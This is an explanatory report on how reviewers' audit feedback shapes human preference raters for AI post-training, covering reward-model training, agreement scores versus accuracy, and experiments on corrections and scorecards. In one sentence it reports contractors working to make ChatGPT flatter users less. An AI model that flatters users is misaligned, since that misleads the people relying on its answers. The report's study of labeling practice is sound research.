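# Audit feedback to preference raters and its effects on how they label

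## How reviewers' verdicts reach the people who rate AI responses

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people, called raters, to compare the systems' answers and say which is better. These judgments are used in post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into an assistant. Employers have a reviewer, often a more senior rater, check some of the finished work. The rater receives the result as a comment on a single item, a score, or a warning that their job is at risk. Employers expect this feedback to improve the labels, but it also teaches raters what their reviewers like, and the two effects look much the same from the outside.

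### Preference comparisons and what they train

A preference comparison is a judgment of which of two or more responses to the same prompt is better, sometimes with a degree of preference. Developers rely on these comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Another reason, which Lambert gives in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on the method, is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. A typical form has five options, running from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used eight, which forces a choice because there is no middle option. The preferred response may still be wrong, since raters pick the least wrong response when none is correct.

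Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out how OpenAI turned such choices into training. Raters compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers then trained a reward model, a second network that takes a post and a summary and returns a single number. Last, they adjusted the summarizing model by reinforcement learning so that its summaries earned higher numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. For one comparison, the loss that the reward model's training minimizes is

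−log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the preferred summary scores one point higher. The reward model then gives the rater's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. Had the rater chosen the other summary, the loss would have been about 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores in the opposite direction. Only the choice enters this formula. A label that a rater changed to satisfy a reviewer counts for exactly as much as one given out of conviction.

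### One item through the loop

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media in September 2026, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The article draws on leaked instruction guides, Slack channels and a person who works with the prompts. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's past requests. The contractor then summarizes what the user wants before rating and critiquing a set of generated responses. One guide describes the ideal style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter less and to stop presenting itself as a person. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

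In an invented item of this kind, a user asks how to deal with a colleague who took credit for her work. Response A recommends a private conversation in three sentences. Response B gives the same advice after a paragraph of sympathy. The rater summarizes the request as one for practical advice, chooses A, and writes that the sympathy in B is padding.

Projects differ in whether a rater's finished items are looked at again. An audit is a check of a sample of those items, by a reviewer or against stored answers. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20% of each rater's comparisons from a pool shared by several raters, so that they could see who disagreed with whom. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes an open dataset of rated responses, reports that every annotation went through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. A manager can also check raters' work without a reviewer by mixing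 in gold items, whose answers are fixed in advance.

A reviewer who receives the item might prefer B because the guide calls for warmth and A has none. He then marks the rater's choice as wrong and may also add a comment. On large projects, reviewing is a separate job. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom are assigned to review the others' work, including checking for the use of AI, and to write feedback on it.

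The rater now has a reason to label differently, but she can't tell from the verdict exactly what to change. She may conclude that the guide puts warmth above brevity, which would apply with any reviewer, or that this particular reviewer likes warmth. "B is warmer" fits both conclusions, and both lead her to choose the warmer response on the next similar item, so no one can tell from her labels alone which one she drew. The difference becomes visible only when she rates an item on which the reviewer's preference conflicts with the guide, or when she gets a different reviewer.

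Reviewers' verdicts reach raters in three forms. A correction gives the reviewer's verdict on one item, with or without an explanation. A scorecard periodically summarizes a rater's audit results, often beside a target or other raters' results. A removal threshold is the audit score below which a manager suspends a rater, retrains her or takes her off the project. A correction with a good explanation can show the rater a consideration she had missed, but a score of 82% on a scorecard doesn't show her which labels to change. The threshold only penalizes mismatches and gives her no information about the responses.

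There is often also a vendor between the laboratory and the raters. According to Lambert, a laboratory that buys preference data first agrees on detailed instructions with the vendor. It then receives the labels in weekly batches, over perhaps six weeks for a small contract, and the first weeks are for calibration. Two of the contractors who spoke to 404 Media worked for such a vendor, Mercor. The reviewer's verdict on response A may therefore depend on how he interprets the vendor's version of what the laboratory wanted.

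### Agreement scores and accuracy

An agreement score is the share of audited items on which the rater's label matches the reviewer's. If a reviewer checks 50 items and 41 labels match, the score is 82%. Accuracy is how often a rater's labels are right by a standard independent of her reviewer. A rater who notices that her reviewer favors long answers can pick the longer one whenever she is in doubt. This will raise her agreement score, but her accuracy may stay the same or fall. When a rater is right and the reviewer is wrong, the mismatch lowers her score. How well agreement indicates accuracy depends on how often the reviewer is right.

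Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, make the general case against treating agreement as correctness. People can agree because they all misread a concept in the same way, or because unclear instructions led them all to make the same mistake. Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that a measurement would come out the same again, but it does not establish validity, meaning that the measurement captures what it should. Their interviewees knew this and pursued high agreement anyway, partly because outsiders expect to see it.

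Another difficulty with preference data is that ground-truth labels often do not exist (*Users as Annotators*, 2025). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some labels do not record a preference at all, because people asked for an opinion they do not hold will make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater makes up an opinion on an item, agreement with the reviewer may mean only that the reviewer made up the same one.

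Accuracy is therefore a demanding standard for preference work, but still a usable one. The nearest practical test is agreement with an independent panel of qualified judges who have never given the rater feedback and whose views she does not know. A panel cannot supply a true answer where none exists, but the rater cannot have raised her score by learning its habits, as she may have done with her own reviewer.

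### A slip, an ambiguity or a difference of taste

Suppose a rater chose response A and the reviewer chose B. The rater may have made a mistake because they were tired or forgot that the guide plainly ranks warmth above brevity. The case may also be ambiguous, because the guide asks for both qualities without ranking them or the user's message doesn't reveal whether she wants comfort or a plan. Or the rater and reviewer may read the guide and the request the same way, but one of them likes plain prose better. Only the first case is plainly the rater's mistake, and even then someone has to check that the reviewer wasn't the one who made it.

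Harvey and colleagues make finer distinctions. They reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects, and identified five sources of trouble. Error means that the person did not follow the instructions. Ambiguity means that the instructions lack the information needed to settle the label, and impossibility means that the item itself lacks it. Subjectivity covers labels that depend on personal values, beliefs or opinions. Identity means that the wrong kind of annotator did the work, as when an AI system supplies labels that should record human preferences. In everyday auditing, ambiguity and impossibility both look like an unclear item, and a reviewer would call subjectivity taste.

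In this scheme, Harvey and colleagues recommend giving annotators feedback only for errors. For ambiguity and subjectivity, they recommend better instructions or a better set of labels, and for impossibility, reprocessing or dropping the data. If a guideline is ambiguous, correcting a rater teaches them a rule that the guideline does not contain, and a rater under a different reviewer may learn the opposite rule. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which annotation managers often treated all low-agreement labels as errors, rejected the work of many annotators and declined to pay for it. The scheme classifies causes, but ten interviews, mostly about legal and educational material, cannot show how common each cause is among commercial preference raters.

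People often differ in what they want from a chatbot. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among chatbot responses written to reflect different values. The prompts were everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with a wedding toast. Preferences varied substantially within each country, so a rater and a reviewer of the same nationality who follow the same guidelines can still prefer different responses.

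Giving the rater the same item again some weeks later would be an inexpensive way to help tell the cases apart. If she changes her label, the first one was probably a slip or a nearly random choice. If she repeats it, the label reflects something more stable, which could be either her taste or a settled misreading of the guide. Harvey and colleagues describe this kind of retest as promising for subjective tasks but almost unused. They cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main computational linguistics archive reported one.

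Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested how much of the disagreement between raters comes from the items themselves, using 720 conversations from Anthropic's public preference data. The raters were 33 graduate students who received an hour of training and deliberately loose instructions. Two students rated each conversation. The students scored each response from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose between the two responses or declared no preference.

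In the choice format, the two raters gave the same answer 59% of the time, which is a kappa of 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. More surprisingly, the response that a student's separate scores implied she preferred matched the preference she stated directly in only 60% of cases. Raters disagreed severely on roughly a tenth of the conversations in each format, but the two sets of conversations overlapped by only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few conversations are ambiguous under all conditions, and that disagreement depends largely on the format of the task and on who does it.

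With two raters per item, some of that instability must be chance, and professional raters with a long guidebook would presumably agree more often than students who had to interpret "quality" for themselves. The result still matters for audits, because a reviewer rarely does the same task as the rater. A reviewer who sees the rater's choice and reasons before deciding whether to approve the item is working in a different format, and that alone will cause some mismatches. The result also means that a project cannot list the ambiguous items once and permanently excuse raters from them.

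### How closely OpenAI's researchers once worked with raters

Stiennon and colleagues cared about feedback because raters in an earlier OpenAI project had approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. For the 2020 study, they therefore kept in close contact with their raters, whom they found through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling firms, Scale and Lionbridge.

The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and argued over the results with a handful of raters before writing instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training, where on some items they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed. During the main work, the researchers showed raters cases where they had disagreed with others, answered questions in a shared chat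 room, held office hours, and sometimes discussed disagreements with a single rater by video. They fired the lowest performers. Raters received all three forms of feedback in some form, although it came from the people who had defined the task.

Stiennon and colleagues explicitly wanted raters to match the researchers. The task was to produce summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they defined labeler accuracy as the rate at which a rater's choice matched a researcher's. This report calls that rate an agreement score. On the comparisons that researchers had labeled most heavily, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). The gap is within the margin of error, so raters probably matched a researcher about as often as another researcher would.

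The second figure is therefore a rough ceiling on the agreement to expect from raters. Two people who had designed the task and knew its purpose still disagreed on about one comparison in four. A manager who demanded 90% agreement on such material would be asking raters to match one researcher far better than his own colleagues did, and raters would most likely reach that level by learning that researcher's habits. Agreement among researchers also ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, so two equally good raters with different assignments could receive quite different scores.

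The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, but that figure does not show how often discussion brought out a fact that one side had overlooked and how often one side gave way. Leaving out the labels of workers with lower agreement did not improve the reward model, perhaps because the loss of data cancelled out the gain in quality, or perhaps because some of the disagreement was never a fault. The study had no comparison group of raters who worked without feedback, so it cannot show how much of the 77% was due to the researchers' efforts and how much to selection.

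### How little laboratories publish

Few companies have described their procedures in this detail since. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, checked the public documents for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba against ten questions, including how the developer hires, selects and prepares raters. Nearly all the substance came from papers of 2022 and 2023, which show that practice varied. OpenAI screened about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT models, partly on their agreement with the developers, whereas Anthropic stated that it did not filter workers by agreement. Chalkidis found no further information on how raters were prepared for GPT-4 and its successors, and none at all for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. He suggests several reasons for the gaps, including trade secrecy, the growing use of AI-generated feedback, and reports that now concentrate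 on benchmarks and new capabilities.

Transparency has declined more broadly. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), AI developers' average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier, although the index also added new indicators and companies. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the whole process. He writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

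The main exceptions are datasets that Nvidia has released for others to train on. The first, *HelpSteer*, used about 200 raters in the United States, and the labeling firm Scale AI was in charge of the reviews. Its successor *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) includes its guidelines and reports that three to five people judged each item independently. The final label is the average of the three scores that agree most closely, so when five people judge an item, the two scores furthest from the rest are dropped. These details show how the labels were cleaned, but not what reviewers told the raters whose scores were dropped or how those raters labeled the next item. For evidence about that, researchers have had to look mostly to crowd work, content moderation, essay scoring and medicine, where people have studied the effects of feedback openly and for longer.

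## Corrections and explanations on single items

A reviewer who disagrees with a label can reply with anything from one word to a long explanation, and a shorter reply leaves the rater more to guess. Several research teams have measured how much people learn from such feedback, mostly on tasks where someone can look up the right answer.

### One wrong label and five corrections

Suppose a user asks why pasta takes longer to cook in the mountains. Response A runs to four paragraphs and includes useful tips on salt and lids, but it also states that water boils at a higher temperature at altitude. Response B explains in two sentences that air pressure is lower there, so water boils at a lower temperature and the pasta needs a few more minutes. B is correct. The rater marks "A much better" because A is more thorough, and the reviewer marks "B much better". He could correct her in any of these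 ways:

| Form of correction | What the rater receives |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Incorrect. |
| Right label | Incorrect. The right label is "B much better". |
| Label with guideline clause | "B much better". See the guide on accuracy: an error on the point the user asked about outweighs extra detail. |
| Worked explanation | "B much better". A has water boiling at a higher temperature at altitude. It boils at a lower one, and that is the answer to the user's question. If the only error had been in the tip about salt, A might still have been better. |
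| Exchange | The worked explanation, then the rater's reply and the reviewer's answer to it. |

The rater learns from the bare verdict only that "A much better" is wrong, which leaves four other labels. She may conclude that she overstated her preference and choose A by a smaller margin next time, which would still be wrong. If the form had only two options, she could work out the right label, so bare verdicts are least useful on the graded forms that preference projects typically use.

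If the rater is given the correct label, she learns which response is better and by how much, and she can reread both to look for a reason. If she knows some physics, she may find the error. Otherwise, the most visible difference is that B is shorter, and she takes that as the reason because it also fits the label.

The guideline clause rules out length, so the rater looks for an error. But if she also thinks that water boils hotter in thin air, she won't find one, and she may decide that the reviewer misread the guide. The clause can only fill a gap in her knowledge of the guide, while the worked explanation also fills the gap in her knowledge of the subject. The explanation's last sentence is probably the most useful for later items, because it shows her where the rule stops applying.

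Only an exchange lets the rater correct the reviewer. She might reply that A's practical advice, to cook the pasta longer, was right, so she treated the error as minor. The reviewer then knows that she saw the error but weighed it differently, and that she doesn't need the physics explained. He may answer that the user asked for the reason, not for advice. Or he may realize that the guide doesn't cover how to weigh a wrong reason against good advice, and should then change the guide and leave the rater's score alone. An exchange also puts the most pressure on the rater to give in. Some of the agreement OpenAI's researchers reached through discussion may have come from one side giving in, and a rater has more reason to do so than a colleague does.

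The closest experiment to a conversation between a rater and her auditor is *Working in Pairs* (2018), in which crowd workers labeled images, read scanned text or transcribed audio. Workers who could talk with a peer did significantly better than those who worked alone. These tasks have checkable answers, and peers can catch each other's mistakes on the item in front of them. An audited rater, however, is talking to the person who grades her, and what matters is how she labels the next item alone.

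### Expert explanations and peer verdicts

The clearest evidence that explained corrections raise accuracy comes from a nutrition study, *Learning from the Crowd* (2016). Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues hired about 240 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker viewed photographs of 20 meals and marked whether each ingredient contained protein, fat, carbohydrate or fiber. A dietitian had set the correct answers in advance. Workers did the first five meals without feedback, the next ten with the feedback given to their group, and the last five without feedback. The change from the first five meals to the last five therefore measures what workers retained after the feedback stopped, though only within the same session.

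Workers initially got about 76% of the boxes right. Their accuracy then changed as follows, in percentage points. The right-hand column covers five ingredients, such as beans and avocado, that appeared in every phase.

| Feedback on the ten middle meals | All ingredients | Repeated ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| Dietitian's answers with explanations | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| Peers' majority verdict with explanations | −0.2 | 1.2 |
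| The same, with the vote count | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Peers' most popular answer | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Full spread of peers' answers | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Only the dietitian's feedback clearly had an effect. The gain from seeing the full spread of peers' answers has a p-value of 0.02, which is weak evidence when six such tests were run. Workers in the dietitian's group received the right answer and the explanation together, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanation added.

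The results for peer verdicts are more troubling for auditing, because people who received them learned nothing measurable. Five workers had judged each common answer, and their combined verdict was right 81% of the time, compared with 76% for workers on their own. Mamykina and colleagues suspect that wrong verdicts made workers doubt things they knew. On nuts, the peers were right only 63% of the time. The groups given peer verdicts also received less feedback, because no peer had assessed some of the answers. Still, the result suggests that a reviewer only slightly more accurate than the rater may not be able to teach her anything. Projects often promote raters to reviewers, and a rater's agreement with earlier reviewers is weak evidence that she is more accurate than other raters.

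Although this task had checkable answers, the workers were partly learning the dietitian's conventions. Most foods contain at least a trace of every nutrient, so the dietitian had to decide which amounts were worth counting. Preference guides contain many similar decisions about how much warmth or detail is enough. But a single dietitian made the nutritional decisions consistently, whereas two reviewers on a preference project may decide the same question in opposite ways.

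### Learning from practice, answers and examples

Anyone who receives corrections is also getting practice, so a simple comparison of early and late work credits the feedback with both. The meal experiment dealt with this by including a group without feedback, which didn't improve. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, separated the two more directly. Their workers answered difficult questions that took several web searches, each with one right answer. Five groups, of 362 to 397 people at the start, differed only in what they did before the five test questions:

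- The untrained group went straight to the test and answered 48% correctly.
- People who first practiced on two questions, with no feedback, got 54%.
- People who practiced on the same two questions and after each one saw the right answer and an expert's written solution got 51%.
- People who read the two expert solutions without attempting the questions got 61%.
- People who checked two other workers' solutions got 55%.

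The two practice groups provide the cleanest test of feedback, since they differed only in whether workers saw the expert's answer afterwards. Seeing it produced no measurable improvement. The apparent benefit of practice itself is also doubtful. Only about a quarter of the people who started in either practice group completed a test question, against about half of the untrained group, so the higher scores of those who remained may reflect persistence rather than training. All the trained groups scored higher than the untrained one, but only reading examples had a statistically significant advantage on both of Doroudi and colleagues' accuracy measures. It was also the cheapest method, at 20 cents a worker compared with $2.44 for practice with answers.

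The same expert solutions thus appeared to help people who read them before attempting the question, but not people who read them afterwards. The researchers think that workers who had already tried the question looked only for what they had got wrong, much as students do with a marked assignment. If they are right, this limits corrections in general, because a correction always comes after an attempt. A project could show new raters a set of comparisons with full reasoning before they label anything, and save corrections for the mistakes that remain.

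Another option is to have people correct others' work. Zhu, Dow and colleagues (2014), in *Reviewing versus Doing*, found that reviewing other workers' output trained people better than doing more tasks of their own. Their tasks were subjective, such as brainstorming new ideas, which makes this one of the few results on work without a right answer. On the search questions, which do have right answers, Doroudi and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between workers who checked others' solutions and workers who practiced. In a second experiment, they had each worker check a short solution and then a long one, and these workers did about as well as those who had read expert examples. Whether a solution was correct seemed to matter little, but people learned more from solutions that set out the steps at length. On a preference project, the reviewer may therefore learn the most from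 an audit.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent baseline for practice on a judgment task. Twenty-five people read AI-generated dialogues in which someone tries to influence an adolescent, and marked which of 20 techniques, such as flattery, the speaker used. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again. After the first round they attended a general question-and-answer session about the task, which did not cover any particular dialogue, so changes in their labels may not come from practice alone.

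Agreement between participants rose only from 0.319 to 0.327, on a scale like that of kappa, and the change was not statistically significant. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the psychologists and communication experts but fell from 0.290 to 0.286 among the teachers, parents and adolescents. Participants also became faster, taking 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6, and more certain of their answers. A language model predicted the group's other labels slightly better when given 30 of the later labels as examples than when given 30 of the earlier ones, so the later labels may have been somewhat more consistent. There were no right answers to check the labels against, so it is unknown whether the later ones were more accurate.

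Participants also changed many of their labels without being corrected. On the second reading they kept, on average, about 65% of the technique labels they had first given. So if a preference project corrects its raters for a month and then finds that a third of their labels have changed, that doesn't show that the corrections had any effect. Growing confidence among the raters is also weak evidence, since these participants grew more confident too.

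### How far one correction carries

The rater could draw several rules from the pasta question that would give the right label there. She could prefer shorter answers, distrust explanations of physics, penalize any factual error, or penalize errors on the point the user asked about. Only the last rule is in the guide. A preference for shorter answers is far too broad and will mislead her when the long answer is correct and the short one is wrong. Distrust of physics explanations is too narrow to help her with a history question. Penalizing every error will seem to work until she compares a thorough answer that has one trivial slip with a vague answer that has none.

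As in the earlier example of the warmer response, the rater's label on the next similar item won't show which rule she learned. Asking her to compare a long correct answer with a short one that contains an error would at least show whether she now just prefers short answers. A project could also pair its corrections, giving her one where the long answer loses and one where it wins, with the reason for each.

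Most questions in the search experiment had tempting intermediate answers, facts that a worker needed to find on the way to the real answer, and many workers submitted these by mistake. Workers who had seen the expert's answers during training did this less often. On one question, 84% of this group answered correctly, more than in any other group, and intermediate answers made up 31% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% in the untrained group. But on the one question without a tempting intermediate answer, only 26% of this group answered correctly, compared with 43% of the untrained group. Doroudi and colleagues infer that these workers had learned to avoid one mistake and little else about searching.

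The researchers also suggest that people who got the training questions right concluded that they were doing well enough and then tried less hard. A rater whose reviewer approves a correct label made with little effort may draw the same conclusion. The researchers came up with both explanations after seeing the results on five questions, so both are hypotheses.

The meal experiment fits the same pattern. Workers who heard from the dietitian gained 11.1 points on the repeated ingredients and 7.5 points overall. The overall figure includes the repeated ingredients, so the gain on everything else must have been below 7.5 points. Workers partly learned facts about particular ingredients, such as that beans contain carbohydrate, which help when those ingredients appear again. Preference raters rarely see the same prompt twice, so this kind of learning helps them less.

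A more recent experiment shows that a single narrow lesson can have a large effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LabelAId*, added automatic prompts to Project Sidewalk, a site where people mark curb ramps, obstacles and other sidewalk features in street images. A classifier used the position of each label and the person's behavior, such as whether they had zoomed in, to estimate whether the label was probably wrong. If it was, a box appeared with a tip and a question about whether the person was sure. The researchers randomly assigned 34 people to work with or without the prompts. Two of the researchers later checked all the labels and disagreed on only 74 of 3,574, so the task had largely checkable answers.

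The two groups placed nearly the same number of correct labels, 1,318 with prompts and 1,347 without, but the group with prompts placed only 165 wrong labels, against 744 in the other group. Four-fifths of that difference came from curb ramps, which accounted for 23 mistakes with prompts and 487 without. One of the tips was not to mark driveways as curb ramps, and one participant described making this mistake until they read a page of common mistakes. The classifier intervened only 172 times, too few to account for the difference one label at a time. More likely, participants learned the rule about driveways and stopped making the mistake, although in groups of 17, a few people who mark every driveway can also produce a large difference.

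On a quiz with pictures of all five kinds of feature, the two groups improved about equally, by 1.31 points with prompts and 1.35 without. Learning one rule about driveways may not be enough to change scores on such a broad quiz. A preference project could likewise see far fewer mistakes of one common type without a general improvement in judgment. That reduction would still be useful if the rule is right, but if the rule is only a reviewer's habit, raters would spread it just as efficiently.

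### Immediate and delayed feedback

LabelAId prompts people within seconds, while they can still delete the label, but a preference rater may wait days for feedback. Suppose she completes 40 comparisons a day and gets feedback on the pasta question after five working days, when she has labeled 200 more. If one in twenty of those pairs a thorough answer containing a serious error with a short correct one, she may have repeated the mistake ten times, and the reward model learns from all ten labels unless someone finds and removes them. She may also have forgotten why she chose A, unless she wrote down her reasons.

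*Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work* (Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2012) argues that feedback has more effect while people are still thinking about the task, but that responding quickly leaves the reviewer little time. In the paper's experiment, one researcher spent about 60 hours over seven days assessing work as it came in, and the team still had to exclude 52 of 207 participants because no assessment had reached them in time. A reviewer in that much of a hurry might well miss errors.

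Gold items avoid the wait because a computer can immediately compare the label with the stored answer. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2021) tested this on workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. The 140 images each contained one to 14 faces. After finishing a gold image, the worker immediately saw the correct boxes next to their own, with a score. The researchers measured accuracy from 0 to 100 by how closely each box overlapped the correct one, and counted a missed face as 0.

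Workers without feedback averaged 73.7. Those who got feedback on gold images averaged 75.5, whether it continued throughout the job or came only at the start. Over a long job, however, accuracy stayed steady only in the group that kept getting feedback. It declined in the group that had feedback only at the start, as it did in the group with none. People need little teaching to recognize a face, so the feedback probably worked mainly by keeping workers careful, which is useful but doesn't show that their judgment improved.

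Even the gain of 1.8 points was not due to feedback alone. Workers who saw gold images were also warned that poor results could exclude them from future tasks, and many left after a few images, which may have removed some of the least careful. In a final version, Hettiachchi and colleagues added bonuses, blocked people who failed repeatedly, gave extra gold images to those who did badly, and displayed a running score. Accuracy rose to 79.3, but it is impossible to tell how much each addition contributed.

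Gold items are also difficult to use in preference work because someone must be sure of the stored answer, and an unbalanced set can bias the people who learn from it. The pasta question would make a good gold item. A choice between two correct answers in different styles would not, because the automatic corrections would enforce one person's taste. None of these teams randomly assigned people to receive the same correction early or late, so the effect of delay on raters can only be inferred.

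### Feedback on matters of judgment

Many preference comparisons lack the checkable answers that tasks about boxes, nutrients and search questions have. The experiment by Dow and colleagues is closer to such comparisons, because there is no single right way to write a product review. Workers on Mechanical Turk each wrote six reviews of things they owned. One group received no feedback. A second group assessed each of their own reviews against a checklist, which included whether the review compared the product with others. A third group received an expert's assessment on the same checklist, along with written comments.

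The expert, a member of the research team, rated every review from 1 to 9 without knowing which group it came from. The average was 5.69 without feedback, 6.01 with expert feedback and 6.35 with self-assessment. Ratings were higher with either kind of feedback than with none, and the difference between the two kinds was not significant. In the self-assessment group, ratings also rose by about a quarter of a point with each new review. The rise with expert feedback was smaller and could have been due to chance.

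Uneven dropout and a small sample weaken these results. The dropout rate was 47% without feedback, 61% with expert feedback and 78% with self-assessment. The researchers point out that weaker writers may have left when they realized that someone would judge their work, which alone could raise the average. After dropout and other exclusions, the analysis covered 105 people, only 20 of whom had assessed themselves.

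The other weakness is that the expert who scored the reviews had also written the feedback, so higher scores in the group that received it may mean better reviews or reviews closer to that expert's taste. In this report's terms, the experiment measured something like an agreement score. The researchers also had several hundred crowd workers who had given the writers no feedback rate the reviews, and these ratings showed no significant difference between the groups. The improvement may have been mainly a closer match to the expert's taste, or the crowd's ratings may have been too inconsistent to detect it, since they agreed only weakly with the expert's.

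There is some independent evidence that feedback helped people improve the piece they were revising. A freelance copy editor who didn't know which version was which gave the revised reviews 5.87 on average and the originals 5.58. Raters who fix a label after a correction may improve that label in the same way, but the employer wants to know whether their later labels will be better.

The self-assessment result is more interesting for preference projects. If people gain as much from checking their own work against explicit criteria as from an expert's comments, a project could ask raters to go through the guide's main clauses before submitting each label. This would take no reviewer time and would not expose raters to one reviewer's preferences beyond what is already in the guide. But with only 20 self-assessors and so many dropouts, the result justifies testing the idea, not yet giving up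 written comments.

Many projects train people through repeated rounds of expert feedback and report that agreement rose. In a careful example, Kumar, Kamdar and colleagues (2026, *When Reviews Disagree*) trained six doctoral students to find contradictions between two peer reviews of the same paper and to grade each one as mild, moderate or strong. Two experts first labeled 75 pairs of reviews and settled their differences. The students then labeled 25 pairs each, went over their mistakes with the experts, and did two more rounds on new pairs. From the third round on, most of them matched the experts on at least 70% of the contradictions, in both the passages they chose and the grade they gave.

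This is probably good training, but the study doesn't show that feedback caused the improvement. No group of students did three rounds without feedback from the experts, so practice may explain part of the result. The researchers also rewrote the guidelines after the first round, and clearer instructions could have raised agreement even without any discussion of mistakes. Since the students learned from the same experts who set the standard, the 70% again measures agreement with those experts.

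One case from this project shows how hard it is to generalize a ruling on a matter of judgment. One reviewer called a paper's evaluation "a good start", while another called it extensive. Some students saw two positive comments and no contradiction. The final label was a mild contradiction, on the grounds that "a good start" implies that more work is needed. A student who received only this label might conclude that the phrase always counts as criticism. A student who also received the reason could apply the ruling to other faint praise, but still wouldn't know how faint the praise has to be.

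After all the training, the students agreed well on which pairs contained no contradiction (kappa 0.81) and which contained a strong one (0.72), but much less on mild contradictions (0.47). Most disagreements were between neighboring grades. Preference raters who mark how much better a response is face the same problem, and corrections will probably help them agree on which response is better sooner than on how much better it is.

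### Feedback written by language models

Worked explanations take a reviewer a long time, so projects have good reason to send only verdicts. A language model could explain each audited item in seconds, and would probably catch an error as plain as the one about boiling water. None of the experiments described here tested explanations written by a model. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a classifier decided when to interrupt with a prompt, but people had written the tips in advance. The experiments also didn't give feedback to people comparing AI responses. The OpenAI work described earlier did, but it had no comparison group without feedback.

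The sidewalk experiment offers some evidence on how people treat feedback from a fallible machine. When the classifier questioned a label for an obstacle, it was right only about 36% of the time, and participants overruled 83% of these prompts. They had placed the label before the prompt appeared, which may have made it easier to keep their own view, and they could check the picture again to see whether something blocked the sidewalk. Regardless of their content, the prompts also made eight of the 17 people who received them feel that an AI was watching their performance, and the researchers suspect that this made them more careful.

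A preference rater can look up the boiling point of water, but she has no similar way to check a model's fluent claim that a paragraph of sympathy is or isn't padding. If she accepts the explanation and labels accordingly, the project will have paid a person to record a model's preference. Harvey and colleagues would class this as the wrong kind of annotator doing the work, and it would be hard to detect because a person entered the label. Until someone tests model-written feedback on preference raters, it is safer to use it on points of fact, where raters can check the explanation themselves.

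## Scorecards and comparison with other raters

A scorecard reduces a week or month of verdicts to a number that managers can easily act on, but the number reflects the reviewer's mistakes and chance as well as the rater's judgment.

### How verdicts become a score

Suppose a reviewer audits 50 of a rater's comparisons on the five-option form. He chooses the same option as she did on 34, prefers the same response by a different margin on 10, and prefers the other response on 6. Her score is 68% if the project counts only exact matches and 88% if it counts agreement on which response is better. A target of 85% therefore means little unless the project specifies its rule. The doctoral students trained by Kumar and colleagues mostly disagreed by a single grade, which suggests that an exact-match rule would penalize raters largely for differences of degree.

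The choice of items also affects scores. A random sample gives a fair picture of a rater's work as a whole, but a reviewer who audits only the comparisons on which raters disagreed will find more mismatches, because those items are harder. A reviewer who sees the rater's choice before making his own may approve borderline labels that he would otherwise have decided the other way, which raises scores.

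### How a reviewer's mistakes lower a rater's score

Take a two-way choice that has a right answer. The rater is right with probability *a* and the reviewer with probability *r*, and neither is more likely to err because the other has. Their labels match when both are right or both are wrong, so

expected agreement = ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If a rater is right 85% of the time and her reviewer is right 90% of the time, she can expect a score of 78%, made up of the 76.5% of labels they both get right and the 1.5% they both get wrong. The reviewer marks some correct labels as wrong, so her score is seven points below her accuracy, and a rater who made no mistakes would score only 90%.

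The same score can therefore mean very different things. A rater who agrees with the reviewer 78% of the time is 78% accurate if the reviewer is never wrong, but about 97% accurate if the reviewer is right 80% of the time. In the second case, the rater is more accurate than the reviewer and should probably be the one giving feedback.

Weak reviewers also make a rater's improvement harder to see. Each point of accuracy she gains adds 2*r* − 1 points to her score, which is 0.8 of a point if the reviewer is right 90% of the time and 0.4 if he is right 70% of the time. If her accuracy improves by five points under the weaker reviewer, her score rises by two.

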